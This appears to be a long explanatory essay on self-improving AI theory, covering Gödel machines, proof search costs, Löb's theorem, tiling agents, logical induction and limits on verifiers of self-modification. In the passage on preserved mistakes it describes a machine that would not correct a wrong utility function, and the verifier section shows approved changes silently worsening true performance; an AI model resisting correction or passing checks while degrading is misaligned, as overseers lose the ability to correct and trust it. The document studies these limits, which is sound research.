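Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem holds for any utility function that people can state formally, and it assumes that the axioms are consistent. If the machine makes a change after proving a target theorem, then making that change has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. The proof is short:

1. At t₁, the machine either runs switchprog or continues to search.
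2. The utility of continuing already takes into account every alternative that the search would find later.
3. By the target theorem, running switchprog has the higher utility, so no later alternative is worth the wait.

A method that accepts any improvement over its current program can settle for a poor one and miss something better. The Gödel machine avoids this, but its optimality is "global" only among the changes that its current searcher would find in the time left. If the machine runs for 100 years and the searcher would need 200 to find a much better program, the theorem does not cover that program.

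The guarantee also makes proofs harder to find, because a proof needs an upper limit on what the machine could get by waiting. At the start, the machine in the example cannot tell whether a two-year plan exists. If it cannot rule one out, it may be unable to prove the target theorem for the ten-year plan. It would then keep searching, even if no better plan existed and the ten-year plan would have brought 80 extra units.

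A proof is easier if the change keeps later options open. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. The faster searcher can find everything the old one would have found, but sooner, so the proof does not have to calculate either utility. He also relaxes the target theorem by replacing > with ≥, which lets the machine change itself once it has proved that the change makes nothing worse. Under this version, an agent with an empty fridge at 8:00 can set off for a shop that closes at 8:30 and work out the best route later.

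### One test for every level

Replacing the problem solver changes how the machine acts, and replacing the proof searcher changes how it finds such replacements. These changes belong to different orders, but the machine applies the same test to both. The utility function covers everything until step T, including later rewrites and their consequences.

Suppose the machine starts the ten-year plan and leaves its searcher running. After five years it finds the two-year plan and switches to it, so it finishes building after seven years and earns 93 × 2 = 186 units. The left-hand side of the target theorem is then 186 instead of 180, because the later change is a consequence of the first. Schmidhuber therefore argues that any proof of a target theorem also covers the later changes that the present one affects, and that no separate "meta-meta" level is needed.

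Schmidhuber is right that a single inequality can judge changes of every order. But the machine may not be able to find the proofs, because a proof may have to cover rewrites that nobody has written yet. Löb's theorem severely restricts how far the machine can trust its own proofs, so it cannot freely argue that future rewrites will be useful because it will have proved them useful.

The design addresses the claim that every level needs a justification from the level above it. The machine justifies every change using one set of axioms and one utility function, but nothing in the machine justifies those. It can rewrite both, as long as it proves that the rewrite is better by its current standards. A machine that earns reward for solving equations therefore cannot switch to a utility function that gives huge rewards for doing nothing.

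The same rule also preserves mistakes in the utility function. If people wrote the wrong function, correcting it would usually count as a loss under that function, so the machine would have no reason to correct it. The first utility function therefore acts as an outer rule, even though the machine can overwrite it.

False axioms can do lasting damage too. Schmidhuber notes that in some dull environments, the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action as fast as possible, and the machine may then delete its proof searcher to save time. Suppose the axioms imply that pulling a lever will always produce a reward, but the rewards stop after a week. The machine could validly prove that it should delete its searcher, and once the rewards stopped, it would have no means of changing its behaviour.

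### Useful changes that the machine ignores

Because of incompleteness, the machine cannot prove some true statements from its axioms. If one of those statements is that a rewrite is useful, the machine never makes the rewrite, however much time it has. Schmidhuber grants that people can construct environments in which the machine never proves any target theorem.

He is not troubled by this, because without a proof "humans cannot do much either". But people often adopt changes that they can't prove useful, observe the results and undo the bad ones, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. Proofs have an advantage when a test would take too long. If a program's value depends on the reward over a whole lifetime, a machine with one lifetime could fully test only one program. A short proof might settle which of two programs is better.

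In *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, Schmidhuber (2009) also refers to Rice's theorem in discussing the machine's limits. By this theorem, no general test can determine whether a program's input–output behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. For example, no test can determine for every program whether it correctly converts all Fahrenheit temperatures to Celsius. Taken to the extreme, this might suggest that only trivial improvements are provably useful.

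Schmidhuber replies that the theorem concerns behaviour on infinitely many inputs, while a machine with a limited lifetime will meet only finitely many. The theorem also does not rule out proving that a particular program has the property, which people regularly do. The reply is sound, but a finite number of cases can still be too many to check one by one. For example, a program that takes a 64-bit input has about 18 billion billion possible inputs.

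The machine also cannot prove statements about parts of its memory that change while it reads them. One such part is the address of the next instruction, which changes with every instruction the machine carries out, including those that read the address. The machine therefore first checks whether the part it wants to read would change during the reading, and if so, it adds nothing to the proof. In the four-bit example, the reading began at step 7,770,000, and the machine needed 5,555 steps to make this check and obtain a valid time for its statement.

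The hardware could partly remedy this by regularly copying fast-changing values to a place where they stay fixed, and the machine can sometimes deduce a value by analysing its own code. The machine may still be unable to determine some values at some moments. This limit is narrower than incompleteness, because many useful rewrites do not depend on such values.

### The search schedule and its constant

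The optimality theorem says nothing about how long the machine takes to find a proof. The first searcher uses a version of universal search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973. It assigns each proof technique w a probability P(w), which is 2^(−ℓ) for a technique of ℓ bits. It then works through phases numbered i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In phase i, it runs every technique whose probability is at least 2^(−i), giving each one up to

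2^i · P(w) steps

It erases a technique's temporary results before trying the next. The techniques use a code in which their probabilities add up to at most 1, so all the runs in phase i together take at most 2^i steps. Each phase doubles the time available. The table gives the figures for a 100-bit technique.

| Phase | Steps for the 100-bit technique | Maximum steps for all techniques |
|---|---|---|
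| 99 | 0 | 6.3 × 10²⁹ |
| 100 | 1 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 105 | 32 | 4.1 × 10³¹ |
| 110 | 1,024 | 1.3 × 10³³ |

If the technique needs 1,000 steps to produce its proof, it first succeeds in phase 110. By then the searcher may have used about 2.6 × 10³³ steps, counting the earlier phases. A computer performing a billion billion steps per second would need about 80 million years to run them. A 20-bit technique that also needs 1,000 steps would succeed within about two billion steps, which a laptop could run in a few seconds.

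The schedule is much better than listing all proofs in order of length, because a short technique can write a very long proof. It is also optimal in a formal sense. If some technique w proves statements of difficulty k in f(k) steps, the searcher needs at most a constant times f(k) steps. Apart from small factors from rounding and earlier phases, the constant is 1/P(w), about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for a 100-bit technique. The constant does not grow with k, so computer scientists who study only how running time grows can leave it out.

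A machine with a limited lifetime cannot ignore the constant factor in its search time. Schmidhuber estimates that the constants in Levin's universal search and in related methods by Marcus Hutter are typically far above 10^1000. In universal search, a program of about 3,300 bits, or 415 characters of ordinary text, is enough to make the constant about 10^1000.

Levin's and Hutter's methods can never reduce these constants, because their search procedures are fixed. A Gödel machine can replace its searcher, and its utility function can reward it for saving actual steps. But it has to use the original searcher to find the first replacement, so the full factor applies at least once.

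There are two ways to make that first search cheaper:

- People can add useful theorems to the axioms, so that the machine doesn't have to prove them from scratch. Each bit this removes from the shortest successful technique halves the constant.
- The searcher can reuse techniques that have already worked. It spends half its time on techniques that begin with the most recent successful one. If a 100-bit technique consists of an earlier 80-bit one and 20 new bits, the factor is around two million instead of 10³⁰.

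Reuse helps only after the first success. Before that, the machine depends on the axioms and probabilities that people gave it. Schmidhuber ends the paper by asking which theorems a practical Gödel machine should have as axioms from the start.

### What P versus NP would change

A problem belongs to P if some program solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. It belongs to NP if a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives an example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Suppose someone wants to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 comparisons, but nobody knows a way to find one much faster than trying every group. The P versus NP problem asks whether every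 problem in NP is also in P.

Formal proofs are solutions of this kind, because a computer can quickly check each line even if the proof was hard to find. The Chinese news report *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (新智元, 2026) describes a 1956 letter in which Gödel raised the question with the mathematician John von Neumann. Gödel wrote that if a machine could find a proof of length n in about n or n² steps, mathematicians could leave yes-or-no questions to it. Such a machine would also work very well as the proof searcher in Schmidhuber's design.

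If P = NP, some program can find proofs in time polynomial in their length. Universal search would then also find them in polynomial time, because it is slower than the best program by only a constant factor. But that factor could be 10^1000, so a proof that P = NP would not necessarily make a Gödel machine practical.

A result from October 2026 shows how large the gap between theory and practice can be. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables, can all hold at once. Researchers had conjectured that every method takes time exponential in the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI disproved the conjecture with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm does the same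 as trying every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and conditions, which no computer could store.

If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can solve the hardest problems in NP, but Fortnow notes that existing programs could still work well on the cases people care about. A Gödel machine needs only the proofs relevant to its own rewrites, and some of those may be easy to find.

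Neither answer would supply a proof for a rewrite that has none, or guarantee that proofs are short. Some short statements have only enormously long proofs, and no program can compute in general how long a proof might have to be. A polynomial-time search takes time proportional to a power of the proof's length, so it could still run longer than the machine lasts.

Whether P equals NP affects only how soon the machine could find a proof. It has no bearing on whether self-reference is coherent, because the self-description, the target theorem and the optimality theorem are the same either way.

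### Where the problem stands

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow wrote that he believes P ≠ NP and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. Diagonal arguments settle the halting problem, but Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) that researchers already know that simulating programs and diagonalising against them is not enough to settle P versus NP.

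In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a related statement about formulas. For a table of numbers with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows and 20 columns, each is a sum of about 2.4 billion billion products. The minus signs allow a shortcut that computes the determinant in a few thousand operations. VP ≠ VNP means that the permanent has no comparable shortcut that uses only addition and multiplication.

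Ordinary programs can do more than that, such as work with individual binary digits. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the result does not rule out a fast ordinary program for the permanent and leaves P versus NP unsettled.

How the result was found matters more for a Gödel machine than the result itself. 新智元 reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote a 70-page paper and 73,000 lines of proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Universal search would also find such a proof eventually, but the factor 1/P(w) would make the search impractically long unless some short technique can produce the proof. Claude's result suggests that a searcher that has learned which steps are promising can avoid much of that factor, whatever the answer to P versus NP. Such a searcher would still need correct axioms about the environment to prove that a rewrite is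 useful there, and those are harder to supply than the axioms of arithmetic.

### "No AGI?"

Arjonilla lists P versus NP among the difficulties for self-referential meta-models and attaches the question "No AGI?" to it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. The answer depends on how strictly one defines "general".

If AGI means quickly solving every problem whose solutions are quick to check, then P ≠ NP would rule it out. This applies to every program, whether or not it refers to itself, so it gives no reason to prefer a fixed top level to a closed hierarchy. If AGI only has to match people, P ≠ NP is no obstacle, since people don't solve every such problem quickly either.

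One of Schmidhuber's examples is an NP-hard problem, which is at least as hard as every problem in NP. The machine receives a map of towns and roads and has to find a short round trip within a fixed time. Its reward is 1 divided by the length of the best route it finds, so a 500 km trip gets twice the reward of a 1,000 km trip, even if the shortest possible trip is 480 km. The machine can therefore benefit from improving its own search method even if it never finds the shortest route.

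## Why a system cannot fully vouch for its own reasoning

A faster search cannot find a proof that does not exist. When a Gödel machine replaces its proof searcher, its later decisions will depend on proofs that the new searcher will find. The machine therefore needs a justification for relying on those proofs, and two theorems of logic limit the justifications it can have.

### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

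Let T be a formal theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. A proof is a text, and numbers can stand for texts, so some statements of arithmetic are about what T can prove. Write □P for the statement that T proves P. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including 0 = 1, so the statement that T is consistent is

not □(0 = 1)

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, is that a consistent T cannot prove this statement. Martin Löb proved a more general theorem in 1955:

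If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The formula □P → P means that if T proves P, then P is true. A mathematician who trusts T's axioms would accept this for every P, but T can prove it only for statements that it already proves. For example, let P be the statement that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. T cannot prove □P → P unless it proves P. Gödel's theorem is the case where P is 0 = 1, because □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is another way to write that T is consistent.

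Löb's proof uses three facts about □:

- A: If T proves P, then T also proves □P.
- B: T proves that □(P → Q) and □P together imply □Q.
- C: T proves □P → □□P.

It also needs a sentence that refers to itself. A construction much like the one in Kleene's recursion theorem gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → P. Now suppose T proves □P → P.

1. By the construction of L, T proves L → (□L → P).
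2. By A and B, T proves □L → □(□L → P).
3. By B again, T proves □L → (□□L → □P).
4. By C, T proves □L → □□L. Together with step 3, this gives □L → □P.
5. T proves □P → P by assumption, so it proves □L → P.
6. That statement is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
7. By A, T proves □L.
8. Steps 5 and 7 give P.

The argument works for any □ that obeys A, B and C, so it does not depend on numbers or on any particular axioms. Most logics of knowledge and belief have rules of this kind. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard ones become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own knowledge or beliefs. A common logic of belief, for instance, assumes that the agent never believes a contradiction, which corresponds to T proving its own consistency. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid the problem.

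### An agent that must trust its successor

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which then approve similar ones, like a pattern of tiles. If the agents act only on proof, the most straightforward design fails because of Löb's theorem, a difficulty Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named the Löbian obstacle.

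*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) examines this problem for an agent with two parts. A suggester, which nobody has to trust, proposes an action and a proof in the formal system T that the action is at least as good as a fallback, such as doing nothing. A verifier checks the proof. The agent takes the action if the proof is valid and uses the fallback otherwise.

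Suppose a warehouse robot works this way and its fallback is to stand still. The suggester proposes moving the robot's program, unchanged, to a faster computer. By reading the program, the robot can prove that its successor will always either stand still or do something that T proves is at least as good. To conclude that the move is safe, it needs this further step for every action a:

□(a is at least as good as standing still) → a is at least as good as standing still

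Suppose T proves, for every action, that if T proves the action is at least as good as standing still, then it is. By Löb's theorem, T then proves that every action is at least as good as standing still, including driving into a shelf. A sensible theory does not prove that, so the robot cannot justify the move in this way, although any engineer would approve it.

The robot has to decide before the successor has written its proofs, so it cannot check them one by one. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the robot must affirm every judgement its successor might make, which is harder than accepting a single one. An agent that leaves its code alone has the same problem, because it also cannot affirm that its present reasoning is sound.

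If the robot and its successor use the same theory, and that theory includes an axiom that whatever the successor proves is true, the theory is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares also show the danger without formal logic, using an agent that wants someone to press a button at some point and does not care when. The agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a good argument that the button will still get pressed later. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it can wait. Every later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

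This is called the procrastination paradox. An agent with ordinary axioms avoids it because the agent cannot prove that waiting is fine, so it presses the button. The obstacle that blocks harmless changes also blocks this bad argument for waiting, so any remedy that allows the changes must still block the argument.

### Does the obstacle stop the Gödel machine?

The Gödel machine's target theorem compares two utilities directly and contains no claim about whether anyone's proofs are true. The obstacle matters only if a proof of the theorem depends on such a claim. Suppose a rewrite leaves every action and every later search unchanged but uses less electricity. The machine can prove the theorem by matching the two futures step by step, without judging the later searches.

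A Gödel machine can rewrite its own proof searcher. Schmidhuber's example was a subroutine that runs twice as fast, so the machine finds the same rewrites sooner. That helps only if those rewrites are good, and the machine's justification for relying on them is that it will have proved they are. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a Gödel machine cannot justify becoming another Gödel machine with the same theory. It could still switch to one with a weaker theory, but they consider this undesirable.

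They also find a difficulty on the other side of the inequality, the value of not switching. If the machine does not switch, it remains a Gödel machine and will later act on whatever it proves. It cannot prove that its own theory is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the machine could prove any target theorem, and by luck it might adopt the best possible program. Since the machine cannot rule this out, it cannot prove that any particular rewrite is strictly better than continuing. Replacing > with ≥ doesn't help, because very few rewrites are provably at least as good as the best possible program.

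Schmidhuber's machine has a limited lifetime, so only proofs short enough for it to find matter. T can prove that no contradiction has a proof of up to n symbols, since in principle it can check every proof of that length or less. Pavel Pudlák showed in 1986 that much shorter proofs of such statements exist, but their length must still grow with n. A finite lifetime may therefore let the machine justify some of the trust it needs in its own reasoning, though a longer lifetime requires longer proofs.

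The machine can therefore still make many ordinary improvements, but the obstacle affects the rewrites that would close the hierarchy, in which the machine replaces its own method of justifying rewrites. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes programs that simulate and modify themselves, and reports a proof that they are equivalent to the Gödel machine and so inherit its optimality guarantee. If so, they probably also inherit the difficulty of finding proofs.

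### A series of theories

Since T cannot prove its own consistency, a natural response is to add the consistency of T as a new axiom. The resulting theory cannot prove its own consistency either, so it needs another axiom, and the regress of levels returns as a series of theories:

T₀ = T

T₁ = T₀ plus "T₀ is consistent"

T₂ = T₁ plus "T₁ is consistent"

Each theory justifies the one below it and needs one above to justify it. Turing studied such series in 1939. He combined all the numbered levels into a theory at level ω, the first transfinite level, then added the statement that this theory is consistent to get level ω+1. He proved that if every number passes some test a computer can carry out, then some theory at level ω+1 proves that every number passes. This result seems at first to overcome incompleteness.

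To define level ω, somebody has to supply a program that lists the levels below it, and many different programs can do this. Let G be the statement that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Write a program that, for each n, checks the even numbers up to n. As long as they all pass, it lists Tₙ. Let W be the theory that combines everything on the list, and let W⁺ be W plus "W is consistent". If some even number fails, the program lists W⁺ instead of Tₙ. (By the recursion theorem, a program may refer to its own list in this way.)

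W⁺ now has a short proof of G:

1. Suppose G is false. The program then finds a failing number and lists W⁺.
2. W therefore includes everything in W⁺, including the axiom that W is consistent.
3. By Gödel's second theorem, W is inconsistent.
4. But W⁺ has an axiom that W is consistent, so G must be true.

This proof gives no reason to believe G. If G is true, the program lists the numbered levels and nothing else, so W⁺ is a proper theory at level ω+1, but if G is false, W⁺ is inconsistent. So one has to know whether G is true before one can know whether W⁺ belongs in the series.

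In 1962, Solomon Feferman strengthened the axiom added at each step. His version states that if the previous theory proves, for each number separately, that the number has a given property expressible in arithmetic, then every number has that property. He showed that some transfinite series of this kind proves every true statement of arithmetic. His series also depends on choosing the right programs at the transfinite levels, and no program can determine in general which choices are right.

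Suppose instead that a computable rule always picks the next theory. A program could then list every axiom the rule ever adds. Together these axioms would form a single ordinary theory, which, if consistent, could not prove its own consistency. The same limit applies to Lu's self-revising agents and Putnam's self-repairing predictors. Any particular stretch of the series can be automated, but no computable rule can complete the series.

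### Successors with weaker theories

An agent can also go down the series. Fallenstein and Soares describe a version in which each theory has an axiom that whatever the theory below it proves is true. An agent that starts with T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and cannot approve another in this way. Starting at a transfinite level only postpones the choice of a number. An agent at level ω can approve a successor at level 1,000 or 1,000,000, but it has to pick a finite level, which then limits how many more rewrites can follow.

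The countdown is not inevitable if the agent needs to trust less. Fallenstein constructed an infinite sequence of theories, all of which prove only true statements, in which each trusts the next one:

Tₙ proves: if Tₙ₊₁ proves P, then P

An agent can follow this sequence through any number of rewrites, but P must be a statement that a computer could refute if it were false, such as "at every time t, the machine has not caused a disaster by time t". Fallenstein and Soares show that many comparisons of utility can take this form. If later rewards count for less and less, those beyond some point can change the total by only a small, known amount, so the comparison reduces to calculations about finite periods.

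*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also had two constructions in which infinitely many agents approve one another without their deductive power ever falling below a set level. These results show that trust does not always have to run out. None of them gives an agent full trust in a successor that uses exactly the agent's own theory, because Löb's theorem rules that out. Fallenstein and Soares described finding a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

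### Probabilities in place of proofs

Löb's theorem is about proof, so an agent that relies on high probability instead might avoid it. A group at a MIRI workshop tried this. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) credits the result to Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, and describes it as a loophole in Tarski's theorem that no sufficiently strong formal language can define truth for its own sentences.

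*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* explains the idea with a self-referring statement: "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If you assign less than 30%, the statement is true, so you should have assigned 100%. If you assign 30% or more, it is false, so you should have assigned 0%. A reasoner that knows its own probabilities exactly therefore cannot assign the statement a consistent probability.

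Christiano's solution is to let the reasoner know its own probabilities to any desired precision but never exactly. If P(φ) is the probability it gives to a statement φ, then for all numbers a and b

if a < P(φ) < b, then the reasoner is certain that a < P(φ) < b

The reasoner can now give the troublesome statement a probability of 30%. It is sure that the statement's probability lies between 29.99% and 30.01%, and it thinks there is a 30% chance that the exact value is slightly below 30%. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a consistent assignment exists for all statements at once.

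This result allows a reasoner to make statements about its own beliefs without contradiction, which a theory containing its own definition of truth cannot do. But the proof does not show how to compute the probabilities, and according to its announcement, the result does not resolve the Löbian obstacle. According to Fallenstein and Soares, the procrastination paradox affects this system in almost the same form.

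There is also a limit much like Gödel's. The rule above describes the reasoner from outside, and the reasoner need not believe that it obeys the rule. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* argues that the reasoner must assign zero probability to the joint claim that it obeys the rule and that its probabilities fit together, so full trust again has to come from somebody outside.

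### A market in mathematical statements

*Logical Induction* (2016) introduced logical induction, a computable method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. For instance, a reasoner with no quick way to work out a very distant digit of π should assign a probability of about 10% to the digit being 7.

In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) describe the method as a market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and its price is the probability the reasoner gives the statement. Every day, a slow theorem prover adds to the list of proved statements and the prices change. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited loss. If the reasoner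 kept missing a pattern that a fast program could find, a trader could use the pattern to make money. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet this standard.

Such a reasoner comes to trust its theorem prover in a limited way. If the prover's theory is consistent, the reasoner learns to assign a probability near zero to the prover finding a contradiction within any computable number of steps. But it never becomes certain that the theory is consistent, because the reasoner's probability for a statement the theory cannot prove stays below 1 even in the limit.

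Trust in its own future beliefs takes more care. It is not enough that the reasoner expects its probability for φ to be the same tomorrow on average. It might give φ a probability of 50% today and expect to be completely certain of the wrong answer tomorrow, and the average would still be right. A better condition would be

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p

If a reasoner fully trusted its later beliefs, then learning that it would later be more than 90% confident of a statement φ would make it at least 90% confident of φ now. This condition fails for the statement "my later probability for this statement is below 90%", because a reasoner that learned its later probability would be above 90% would know that the statement was false.

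Garrabrant and colleagues therefore blur the condition. In place of a sharp test for whether the later probability is above p, they use a quantity I that rises gradually from 0 to 1 over a narrow range of width δ. With p = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, I is 0 for a later probability of 0.9 or less, 0.5 for 0.905, and 1 for 0.91 or more. Their self-trust theorem is that, in the long run,

expected value of (I, counted only if φ is true) ≥ p × expected value of I

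approximately. If the reasoner expects I to be 0.6 on average, for example, it gives at least about 0.54 to the left-hand side. It trusts its later self about as much as that self will trust φ, as long as nobody asks for the later probability to unlimited precision. The blur also handles paradoxical statements, since the reasoner's probability for one with a threshold of p converges to p.

This comes closer to self-trust than any of the proof-based remedies, because the reasoner trusts all its conclusions, including those it has not proved. But the theorem holds only in the limit, and the known bounds on convergence time are poor, so an agent about to rewrite itself could not tell from the theorem whether its trust was warranted yet. Garrabrant and colleagues add that the method uses its resources inefficiently and does not make decisions.

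### Agents that do not want to change each other

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts with decisions instead of beliefs. By its definition, an agent trusts another if it would not choose to modify the other when given the chance. The two can be the same agent at different times. The paper considers agents that maximise expected utility and do whatever they would have wanted to commit to beforehand, a rule known as updateless decision theory.

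Suppose an agent chooses its actions for every situation in one calculation, and its reward depends only on what it does, not how it thinks. For any plan in which the agent rewrites itself, there is an equally good plan in which it acts the same way without the rewrite, so it never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because there is only one decision, so no agent has to trust another, and because no realistic agent could work out its whole life in advance.

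An agent that makes each choice separately can have good reason to modify itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other press is red, pressing red is worth $4 on average and pressing green $2. It may therefore press red both times and get $5, although a fixed rule to press green would have earned it $10.

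Demski and colleagues therefore assume that the agent expects no such coordination failures. They also assume that each self-modification changes only one response, and that the agent knows its decision rule but not necessarily what it will choose. They prove that under these assumptions the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. This meets Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's demand that an agent be able to trust a successor whose actions it cannot predict.

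One very strong remaining assumption is that the agent expects its later choice to be worth at least as much as the best available option, without knowing which option that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The proof also uses expectations about expectations, so it needs something like Christiano's probabilities to avoid paradox. Demski and colleagues hope to build a more realistic version on logical induction, but a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, which is a serious problem for an agent that is supposed to honour the commitments it would have made at the start.

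This kind of trust also doesn't show that the agents are right, because two agents with the same mistaken goal would not want to change each other.

### No verifier recognises every improvement

A designer might use a separate program, rather than the system itself, to check each proposed change. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Self-Improvement Problem* what such a verifier can guarantee. Their verifier V, which they call a certifier, takes the current program p and a proposed replacement q. It must always halt and output 1 to approve the change or 0 to reject it. A score J, which need not be computable, measures how good a program is. V is sound if it approves only real improvements, and complete if it approves all of them.

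They prove that no V can be both, even for a very simple score. Let J be 1 for a program that halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 for every other program. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. By the recursion theorem, there is a program q that does the following on input 0:

1. Run V on p and q.
2. If V approves, output 0.
3. If V rejects, output 1.

If V approves q, then q scores 0, so V has approved a change that is no improvement. If V rejects q, then q scores 1, so V has rejected an improvement. The same argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour and ranks some possible behaviour above another.

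Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to Rice's theorem. They go further by considering a searcher that only has to return one improvement if a generator proposes any, and that may even read the generator's code. In their counterexample, the generator proposes a program q first and then only copies of p. The program q runs the searcher on this generator and outputs 0 if the searcher picks q, and 1 otherwise. So q is an improvement exactly when the searcher does not pick it, and the copies of p are never improvements.

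Several ways round the theorem fail:

- **Random choices.** If a verifier is right with probability at least 2/3 on every input, a second program can go through all its possible coin flips and take the more likely answer. That would give a verifier that is always right, which is impossible.
- **Secrecy.** If nobody can read V's code, it is harder to construct q, but q still exists.
- **Memory.** A verifier that changes with experience has a counterexample for each state it can be in.

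### What a verifier can still do

The theorem rules out only a verifier that is both sound and complete for all programs. A verifier can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by approving everything. A more useful verifier approves a change only if it comes with a valid proof, as in the Gödel machine. This verifier is sound if its proof system is sound, but it misses infinitely many improvements. A program can list all the changes it would approve, but no program can list all the real improvements, because q may improve on a p that runs forever, and no general method can confirm that a program runs forever.

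A verifier can also have a third answer, "undecided". It could search for a limited time for a proof that q is an improvement or a proof that it is not, and answer "undecided" if it finds neither. It then never has to give a wrong answer about the troublesome q. If q treats "undecided" as a rejection, q will be an improvement that the verifier did not recognise.

Restricting the class of programs or the score helps more. Suppose a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within a fixed number of steps, and the generator makes a limited number of proposals, each within a time limit. A searcher can then run every proposal up to the limit and return the first improvement. The counterexample no longer works, because q would have to run the whole search inside itself. That takes longer than the limit, so q scores 0. Moser and colleagues also leave open the possibility of using verifiers with more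 computing power than the proposer, or languages for describing changes whose effects a program can always work out. Their theorems do not apply to people, because they do not treat people as programs that always halt with an answer. This does not show that people would judge every change correctly.

Systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine already use limited tests and limited numbers of proposals, so they are in the bounded setting. Guarantees there cover only the bounded score, and a series of approved changes can make the true score worse. Moser and colleagues construct an example in which each version trades slow successes for fewer fast ones. With six tasks, it runs as follows:

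| Version | Tasks solved in time | Tasks solved too late | Tasks failed | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Every change passes the test, yet the final version solves half as many tasks as the first. Nobody in the example tries to deceive the verifier, and no program refers to itself. Occasionally retesting old versions with a longer time limit would reveal the loss. A verifier that required proof of a higher true score would have rejected these changes, but it would also reject good changes that have no proof.

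## The limits of predicting oneself

A learner that cannot prove a change is good might instead try to forecast what it would do after the change. Three obstacles limit such forecasts. A system may see the forecast and do the opposite. A system that simulates itself in full cannot finish before it has to act. No single method can forecast every program. These obstacles have different causes and remedies, though writers on the subject often treat them as one.

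### A device that does the opposite

In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows the laws of physics and the position of every particle, and can therefore work out the whole future. The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in 1965 that some behaviour would escape even this predictor. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, illustrates the difficulty with a box that has a red light and a green light:

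1. The laws of physics and the state of the world at one time determine everything that happens later.
2. A predictor inside that world knows the laws and the state, and it can calculate as fast as it needs to.
3. Somebody can build a box that flashes green if it receives the forecast "red", and red if it receives the forecast "green".
4. The predictor has to give the box its forecast before the box flashes.
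5. The forecast "red" is therefore wrong, and so is the forecast "green".

The first two premises seem to guarantee a correct forecast, but the next two rule one out. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability, and they call a box of this kind a counterpredictive device. The box needs no free will or randomness, because two crossed wires are enough to make it do the opposite of what was forecast.

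A box that flashes either red or green can respond to a forecast of its color in only four ways. If it always flashes red or always flashes green, exactly one forecast is right. If it flashes whichever color is forecast, either forecast is right. If it reverses the forecast, neither is right. A correct forecast is a fixed point of the box's response, and reversal is the only response without one.

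In Scriven's own version, the person isn't told the forecast but works it out himself from the same information the predictor has, then does the opposite. Ismael notes that this version raises the question of who calculates faster, which the box avoids because the forecast always has to come before the flash. *A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) mentions as forerunners Karl Popper, who suggested in 1950 that paradoxes like Gödel's can prevent a system from predicting its own behaviour, and Donald MacKay, who argued in 1960 that free choices are logically indeterminate.

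*Self-Prediction* (Oldenquist, 1967) describes another regress, which arises when a person tries to predict her own decision from its causes. Before she can rely on her forecast, she has to check that making it will not change her decision. The result of that check might also influence her, so she has to check for that influence too, and so on. Astronomers who predict a supernova do not have this problem, because their forecast does not affect the star.

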